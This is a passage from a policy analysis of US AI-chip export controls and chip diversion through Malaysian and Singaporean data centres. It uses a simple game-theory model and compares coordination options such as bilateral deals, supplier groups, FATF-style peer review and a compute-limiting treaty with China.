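There is much less public evidence about whether these countries have enough trained officials. Checking a chip's classification or tracing a company's owners through several countries takes specialised staff, and even BIS has struggled to finish its inspections abroad. Smaller governments probably find it harder. But Malaysia's central bank, tax authority, police and customs have worked on chip smuggling, so a lack of investigators alone doesn't explain why the country has no rule on tenants.

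Officials also need a local law to act under, which is why Singapore relies on fraud charges and Malaysia's trade minister saw no way to investigate a company that buys chips for its own use. But the lack of a law explains delay better than it explains never acting, because parliaments can pass laws, and Malaysia's government used an existing one to create its export permit in 2025. A government that knowingly leaves a legal gap open for years probably has another reason, such as protecting investment or avoiding a dispute with China.

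### Doing business with both sides

Malaysia's prime minister was in Shenzhen for a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders the week the American rule took effect. The Star's *Malaysia draws RM9.2bil in indicative investment proposals from China* (2026) reports that meetings with Chinese companies during the trip produced proposals worth 9.2 billion ringgit. The proposals are not firm commitments and equal only about 7% of the data-centre investment approved earlier in the year. But the trip shows why Malaysia would rather not pass a law that singles out Chinese customers, even though its trade minister was telling data centres that week to comply with American rules that do so.

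According to Mustaffa, the United States accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and China for about 38 billion. A Malaysian government that openly sided with either country would risk losing a lot of investment.

American and Chinese interests in the industry also overlap. Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, owns Bridge Data Centres, which depends heavily on ByteDance. Garcia Herrero notes that American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre companies. A Malaysian law that drove out ByteDance could therefore hurt American investors as well as Chinese ones.

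China has called the November rule coercion and threatened countermeasures. A host government that enforced the rule as its own policy might anger China too. Telling companies to obey American law for their own protection is safer, since the government can say it is only giving advice. Malaysia has done something close to this, but ministers seldom explain such choices publicly, so the motive must be inferred from their actions.

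### Waiting for American policy to settle

Suppose Malaysia had started writing a law in February 2025 to match the AI Diffusion Rule. By May, the Trump administration had abandoned the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the promised replacement was never fully defined.

Other American policies changed just as quickly. In November 2025 BIS suspended its rule on listed companies' subsidiaries about six weeks after issuing it (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 BIS made it easier to get a licence to sell H200 chips to China, and in July it gave the UAE better terms. The November rule then tightened access for five other countries.

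The rules may soon change again. That suspension and the trade truce between the United States and China both end on 10 January, and Garcia Herrero expects the effect of the new controls to depend on talks before then. BIS is accepting comments on its rule until 19 January. A government that waits until February to legislate will therefore know much more than one that does so in December. Malaysian companies also want more certainty. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support in dealing with the licensing requirements.

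Uncertainty about American rules is a good reason not to copy an American threshold into local law, but it doesn't justify failing to count chips or record large customers. A government would need that information under almost any version of the rules.

### A game between two host countries

Even a government that wants stricter rules may hesitate if it expects a neighbour to take the business it turns away. In a simple game that illustrates the problem, countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules without knowing the other's choice. Each country receives an invented score that combines its income, its access to American chips and its security.

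| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A is lax | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B is strict, A gets 11 by being lax and 8 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 6 by being lax and 3 by being strict. A therefore gains 3 by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up lax and get 6 each, although each would get 8 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

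An outside power can change the result by penalising lax countries. The expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, has to be more than the 3 that a country gains. With a 10% chance of detection:

0.10 × penalty > 3, so the penalty must exceed 30

That is almost three times the highest score in the game. A threat this large may be hard to believe, because carrying it out could also hurt the country making it. If A and B think Washington would punish only half of the countries it catches, the penalty has to exceed 60. Better detection reduces the penalty needed. With a 50% chance of detection and certain punishment, a penalty above 6 would be enough.

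The model leaves out a good deal. Real governments make this choice again and again, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each country stays strict until the other is lax, and is then lax for good. Breaking the arrangement brings 3 extra points this year but costs 2 in every later year, because both countries get 6 instead of 8. If *d* is the value a country places on a point next year compared with a point today, staying strict is worthwhile when:

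2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 3, so *d* ≥ 0.6

Two fairly patient governments could keep each other's controls strict without outside penalties. But each would have to notice when the other became lax, which is difficult if neither knows who rents the chips in the other's data centres.

The model also has only two players, while refused buyers can choose among dozens of countries. China and the United States are not players, though either could change the scores with threats or rewards. The model also omits partly strict rules and the possibility that customers stay in a strict country for its cheap power or good network connections.

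The most doubtful assumption is that both countries prefer joint strictness. A host government that isn't worried about Chinese AI might score joint strictness at 5, below the 6 it gets when both are lax. It would then have no reason to want an agreement with its neighbour. Helping the two hosts trust each other wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement would be with Washington over what the controls are worth.

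The November rule has probably reduced the benefit of having lax controls, at least for countries that want American chips. A country with lax controls gains little from Chinese customers if its data centres can't borrow money to serve them.

### What Washington threatens, and whether it works

In the November rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could do the most harm, because they might affect industries unrelated to AI. A country that sells a lot of electronics or clothing to the United States could lose more from them than it earns from Chinese data-centre tenants. But Commerce has promised only to consider these penalties, and its summary doesn't define tolerating evasion. A government can't easily tell whether passing a register law would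 be enough, or whether it would also have to prosecute someone.

American pressure seems to have changed behaviour before. China allowed more inspections after BIS threatened in 2022 to penalise companies there, G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and Malaysia told its data centres to avoid Megaspeed soon after BIS listed the company.

In these cases, governments and companies agreed to fairly narrow requests. Getting a country to permanently police its data centres' customers is harder, and none of these examples shows that threats can achieve it. Malaysia's plan for a data-centre law isn't good evidence that they can, because the trade minister announced it four days before BIS published its threat. Partner governments can also put pressure on the United States, and their objections helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule.

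Washington has weakened its threat to penalise countries that tolerate evasion by also penalising two that took steps against it. Malaysia introduced an exit permit and Singapore helped BIS inspect Megaspeed, yet BIS put both on the November list. They now face new licence requirements, which are one of its penalties for tolerating evasion. In the game, a penalty doesn't change any country's choice if it applies to strict and lax countries alike. BIS may have thought the two countries' efforts inadequate, but its summary doesn't explain what a country must do to get off the list.

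### The host countries' objection

Host countries can fairly complain that the controls serve American interests. BIS says the aim is to protect American national security, while Malaysian or Thai companies would lose customers and their governments would pay for the inspections. A host government may have its own reasons to keep powerful AI from certain users, but BIS hasn't shown that its threshold of 758 H100s reflects any danger to Malaysia.

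American officials can reply that the chips depend on American technology and that nobody has a right to buy them without conditions. That is a good answer to a country that objects to any conditions, but not to the complaint that the conditions are unequal. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import H100s even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals, while an American competitor in Malaysia can import them without one. If Chinese tenants leave, American cloud companies could also take over the empty space, perhaps at a lower rent. BIS can defend the difference on the grounds that American companies are easier to punish, but to a Malaysian competitor it looks like protection for American business.

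Most data centre work is legal and unrelated to the dispute, such as hosting shops, social media and company records, often on chips too weak to need a licence. The Star's *Malaysia's broader data centre industry less exposed to US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the remote-access restrictions should affect the wider industry less. The objection is therefore weaker against the remote-access rule, which applies only to large Chinese-owned users of advanced chips, than against the five-country licence requirement. Under that requirement, a local company that wants a few H100s to build a Thai or Malay language model has to wait for approval from Washington, while a German company building a German one does not.

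## What coordination would require

A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s in each of ten countries keeps each rental below the American threshold, and the ten governments could miss the total of 7,000 even if they all had excellent laws. To detect the total, they would have to record the same facts and let each other use them.

### The minimum

A joint regime would need at least these six elements:

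| Element | Gap it closes | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and thresholds | Buyers pick the country whose rules don't count them | The US counts TPP; other governments count power, chips or FLOP |
| Shared record of chips and end users | Buyers split orders among countries, or chips vanish between sale and delivery | Reports to BIS on some shipments; Malaysia's proposed register, which leaves out tenants |
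| Ownership data | Front companies hide the real customer | National company registers of uneven quality, and sellers' own checks |
| Mutual inspections | Companies keep false records | BIS visits, if the host government agrees; Malaysian visits to data centres |
| A local offence for diversion | Conduct breaks only American law | Fraud charges in Singapore; Malaysia's exit permit |
| A cost for staying outside | Buyers move to a country that doesn't take part | Threats in BIS's November rule |

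Agreeing on definitions is easier than it looks, because countries could record the model and number of chips in a data centre and keep their own units. Officials can use those two facts to convert any country's figure into the others. For example, a data centre with 1,000 H100s has 15.8 million TPP under the American rule and 1,250 kilowatts of computing equipment under the EU's energy directive, and Malaysia's proposed law would count it as 1,000 graphics processors. A developer using all of it would reach the EU AI Act's training threshold after about 292 days.

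The size at which recording starts matters more. If recording started at 758 H100s, where the US licence requirement begins, the company with ten contracts for 700 would never be recorded. If it started at 100, the company would need at least 71 sites to rent 7,000 chips unrecorded (7,000 ÷ 99 ≈ 70.7).

The record also has to include each customer's ultimate parent company, so that ten subsidiaries don't look like ten separate companies. Each government could keep its own list, rather than adding to a shared database, and answer narrow questions from the others, such as how many chips a given parent company rents in its territory. Cloud companies would accept this more readily than handing their full customer lists to Washington.

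A good candidate for the local offence is lying to a seller, data centre or official about who will own or use advanced AI chips. Singapore could adopt this without enforcing American export law, since its own parliament would decide which statements companies had to make. If several countries used similar wording, prosecutors requesting evidence from another country would also find it easier to show that the conduct was a crime in both places.

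### Who has to belong

Governments could use these elements for two quite different purposes, and the choice decides who can join.

A regime to deny computing power to China as a rival would exclude China, because members would share information about Chinese customers and could hardly do so if China were a member. It would need the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and the host and transit countries where Chinese companies might look for them.

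A regime to limit dangerous AI development everywhere has to include China, because Chinese companies train large models and China is building its own chip industry. It also has to bind American developers. Much of the November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, which has no bearing on whether its model can help somebody design a pathogen.

### One country at a time

Singapore and the United States are attempting the most limited form of coordination. The journalist Wong reports that they plan to combine information sharing with enforcement by the United States. They haven't published terms, but existing powers suggest how the arrangement could work.

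Suppose BIS has doubts about a Singapore company that has bought 2,000 H100s. Singapore looks up the directors, questions them and traces the payments under its own law, then tells BIS what it may share. If the chips are in Singapore, local officers accompany BIS to inspect them. BIS decides whether to refuse further licences, and Singapore prosecutes anyone who lied.

This falls apart if the chips are in Johor, where neither government can inspect them. Singapore and Malaysia need an agreement with each other at least as much as either needs one with Washington. For the United States and the five countries on its November list, five agreements would connect everyone to Washington, but connecting every pair would take 15:

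6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15

Washington could instead pass information between its partners, which would require only five agreements. But Singapore spent 16 months asking American authorities for help with Super Micro and got little. A mechanism that only helps the United States would repeat that problem. BIS already gives host governments 60 days to arrange an inspection before it penalises the company involved, and Singapore could reasonably ask for a deadline for American responses to its own requests.

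Bilateral deals also give each country different terms, as the Gulf agreements did, so a country that accepts strict terms may see its neighbour get the same chips under looser ones. Their advantage is that two governments can start without waiting for others.

### Groups of suppliers

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies used a committee called CoCom to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. A member generally needed every other member's agreement to sell a restricted item to the Soviet Union. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) cites CoCom as a precedent for a new group of supplier countries.

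CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* recounts that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime, replaced CoCom after the Cold War. Its members agree by consensus on which weapons and dual-use goods to add to its control lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions. Any member, including Russia, can therefore block a new control but not another member's sale.

According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and security, Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and the group has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members did update entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes in 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Admitting new members also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export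 control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that blames Russia for holding up admissions.

Even without Russia, Wassenaar would lack members it needs to address chip diversion. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, China, the UAE or any of the five countries on BIS's November list.

Wassenaar has been useful despite Russia's veto. SIPRI notes that members discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there before adopting them nationally. According to SIPRI's review of export control regimes, the veto has led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt blocked proposals themselves. Technical experts can therefore still agree on a definition at Wassenaar for their governments to adopt. This works less well if American officials don't attend, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted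 its staff's travel to the meetings.

Smaller coalitions avoid the veto. In September 2024, BIS created a licence exception that lets American companies export certain emerging technologies without individual licences to countries that have written equivalent controls into their own law. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts 11 countries that had adopted or announced such controls: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exception covers 24 technologies, but not all of them for every country.

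The usual obstacle to coordination is money. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official under President Clinton, told Congress that for the most advanced economies in Wassenaar, "China is an important market, not a threat" (quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026). If a supplier gives up Chinese sales, a competitor in another country may take them.

The objection is strongest for ordinary goods with many makers and weaker for high-speed memory and ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands can refuse to license without losing the sale to a competitor. A handful of governments could agree on controls for these products first and leave products with more makers for later. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have the United States work with partner countries to apply American restrictions to those countries' exports of chipmaking equipment.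 SIPRI reports warnings that this would probably fail unless Washington also resumed serious negotiations on export controls.

A supplier coalition adds less for finished chips, because American law already covers Nvidia's chips wherever TSMC makes them. It also does not help with rentals, which happen long after the chips have left the suppliers.

### What Pax Silica adds

Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, began in December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan. Its membership is better suited to controlling chips than Wassenaar's because it includes both suppliers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and hosts, such as Singapore and the UAE. But the June member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not include Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

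Ten nations signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on supply-chain cooperation. The infrastructure they want to protect includes ports and logistics systems, so a working group could plausibly address chip diversion.

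Singapore was one of the ten members, but the next day BIS announced that it presented a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and that its companies would need licences. Membership evidently does not guarantee easier access to chips, which is the main benefit a host country would want.

Bean writes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. That seems right, mostly because the alternatives are worse. Suppliers already talk to several hosts through Pax Silica, and no member has Russia's reason to block a chip control. The group would be much more useful if members that kept a shared record of chips and tenants got licences faster.

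The most practical project so far is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-verification system that the State Department wants to try in Panama. It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use cryptography to verify shipments, and direct inspectors to suspicious ones. Smugglers who declare servers as "computer parts" might get past a check of one record but would find it harder to keep all of them consistent. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. The outlet could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

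### Peer review with consequences

Money launderers, like chip smugglers, look for the country with the weakest checks. The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF publishes 40 recommendations, and teams of officials from other countries assess how well each country's laws match them and whether those laws work in practice. FATF can't fine a government, but it puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they fix them, and the worst on a blacklist.

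Banks impose much of the penalty on a grey-listed country. They treat the country as risky, ask customers from there more questions and sometimes stop doing business there. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed.

A FATF-style review of computing power could send reviewers to Malaysia to pick 20 large rental contracts, trace the tenants' owners and check that the chips are still in the building. If Malaysia did badly, it would be listed as a warning to chip sellers and lenders. Lenders would probably pay attention, since they already reacted strongly to the November rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil and China all belong to FATF, so the procedure would be familiar to them.

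Governments can pass good laws and then fail to enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws against money laundering, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many were much weaker at making them work. Reviewers of computing power would have a big advantage over FATF's reviewers, because Nvidia's sales records give at least a rough number of chips that should be in a country, while nobody knows how much laundered money passes through it.

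Making reviews fair is harder. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for how well it could identify the owners of companies, yet it has never been on the grey list. Host countries already complain that American companies get better terms under the chip rules. They would have little reason to trust a review that examined rentals in Johor but not in Virginia, so the United States would have to accept inspections of its own data centres.

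Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply a similar idea to AI safety. They propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. Its auditors check whether a country's regulators apply them.
3. Member countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
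4. They can also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

Certifying governments spares the organisation from inspecting every developer, and a small country that wants to sell abroad has a strong reason to qualify. The import ban looks nearly unworkable, though, because a customs officer could not tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country had used a local AI model to help design a washing machine. Restricting chip exports is much more practical because there are few suppliers and the United States already licenses their products. The scheme could start with those restrictions and omit the import ban.

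It also covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude the military programmes that worry BIS most, although a government could hardly run a large military programme without some of the same chips.

### A treaty that includes China

Bilateral deals and supplier groups leave American and Chinese companies free to train whatever they like on the chips they have. A treaty could limit both. One detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

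The 16-chip limit sounds extreme, but it follows from the limit on training. At 40% of their peak speed, 800 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 37 days:

800 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (3.2 × 10^17) ≈ 3.2 million seconds

They would draw only about a megawatt, which is easy to hide in an ordinary factory. Sixteen H100s would need about five years.

Inspectors would first have to account for the chips. They could track new ones with the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU*, and governments would have to declare those already sold. Inspectors would then have to check how the chips were being used. In one method, a developer regularly saves a fingerprint of the model during training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors later choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them on trusted hardware. If the developer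 lied about the training, the results shouldn't match.

The technology for verifying compliance isn't ready to support a treaty between rival countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, which rely on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. It also finds that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

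Chips that have already been sold are also a problem. If governments lost track of 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would be missing. Together, those could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours.

Supporters can reply that inspectors don't need to find every chip if they can find big clusters quickly. Somebody would have to bring the 200,000 chips together, and a site drawing 250 megawatts is hard to miss. This argument supports a high limit on training better than a low one. Enforcing a ban at 10^26 FLOP would mostly involve watching large data centres, while a ban at 10^24 would require searching factories for a few hundred chips. Better algorithms would also push governments to lower the limit over time, making inspection harder.

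The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls the dialogue a safety channel. On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

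The only detail to emerge from Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use it, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a useful promise, but neither side can check it by counting chips. Neither leader is known to have offered inspections or a limit on training.

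### Do chip controls make a treaty harder?

China would have to trust inspectors enough to let them into its data centres, and American controls give it reasons not to. Its regulators suspect that Nvidia's chips could track or disable Chinese computers, and information collected for a safety treaty could also help BIS find smuggled chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the Pax Silica signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

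SIPRI argues that the United States and China have both damaged trust by using export controls for coercion. The United States has used them as leverage in trade talks, and China has responded with controls on critical minerals that go far beyond the multilateral lists. SIPRI suggests reviewing China's stalled applications to join the Wassenaar Arrangement and two other regimes, but concedes that China might not stop using its controls coercively even if other countries did.

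Export controls also create practical problems for a treaty. An accurate declaration of China's chips would have to include smuggled ones, which would give American prosecutors evidence against the people who supplied them. A treaty would therefore probably need an amnesty. The controls encourage China to make more of its own chips, so a growing share of its supply would come from factories that foreign inspectors have never seen.

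The opposite view is that China will accept limits only if the United States has something to offer or threaten. China would have little reason to stop an AI race it expected to win. A shortage of chips among its developers would give it more reason to slow the race, and the United States could offer advanced chips in return for inspections. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers in a similar bargain. An American lead might also make it easier for the United States to slow its own companies without fearing that China would overtake them.

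The November summit supports this view a little. Xi met Trump three days after BIS announced the new rule and still agreed to guardrails, so the controls haven't ended the talks. But the promises were so vague that China gave up very little, and they don't show that pressure could persuade China to allow inspections of a data centre in Shenzhen.

Chip exports also give Washington leverage only if it is willing to trade them. The 18-month ban on Blackwell exports in the defence bill would stop a president from offering China those chips. China may also want the chips still on offer less than Americans assume. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for H200s as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply, although he thought they were many years behind. If they are that far behind, the United States has some time to make an offer, but the offer will be worth less each year as Chinese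 chips improve.

### Comparing the models

No government has published a budget for any of these, so the costs and starting times below are rough judgements.

| Model | Members needed | Gap closed | Cost | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral enforcement | The US and one host or transit country | Missing company records and inspections in that country | Low, mainly officials' time | Months |
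| Supplier group | The US, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | China buys equipment or memory from the supplier with the weakest rules | Lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation | Months for matching national rules; longer for Wassenaar |
| Peer review or certification | Most host countries and the main chip suppliers | Weak enforcement, and buyers moving to the next country | Moderate for reviews; lost investment for countries that fail | Several years |
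| Treaty with inspections | The US, China, chip suppliers and major hosts | Large training runs anywhere, including by members' own companies | High: permanent inspectors and limits on domestic developers | Years, and only after a political agreement |

Peer review may take longer than its supporters hope. FATF was founded in 1989 but didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000. A compute regime could borrow FATF's methods, but would still have to write standards, train reviewers and persuade members to let them in.

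Governments can begin with bilateral agreements and add other forms of coordination later, provided that they collect compatible records. If Malaysia's data-centre law covered large tenants and their ultimate parent companies as well as chips, Malaysia could use the same records to answer a question from Singapore next year and one from an international inspector later.
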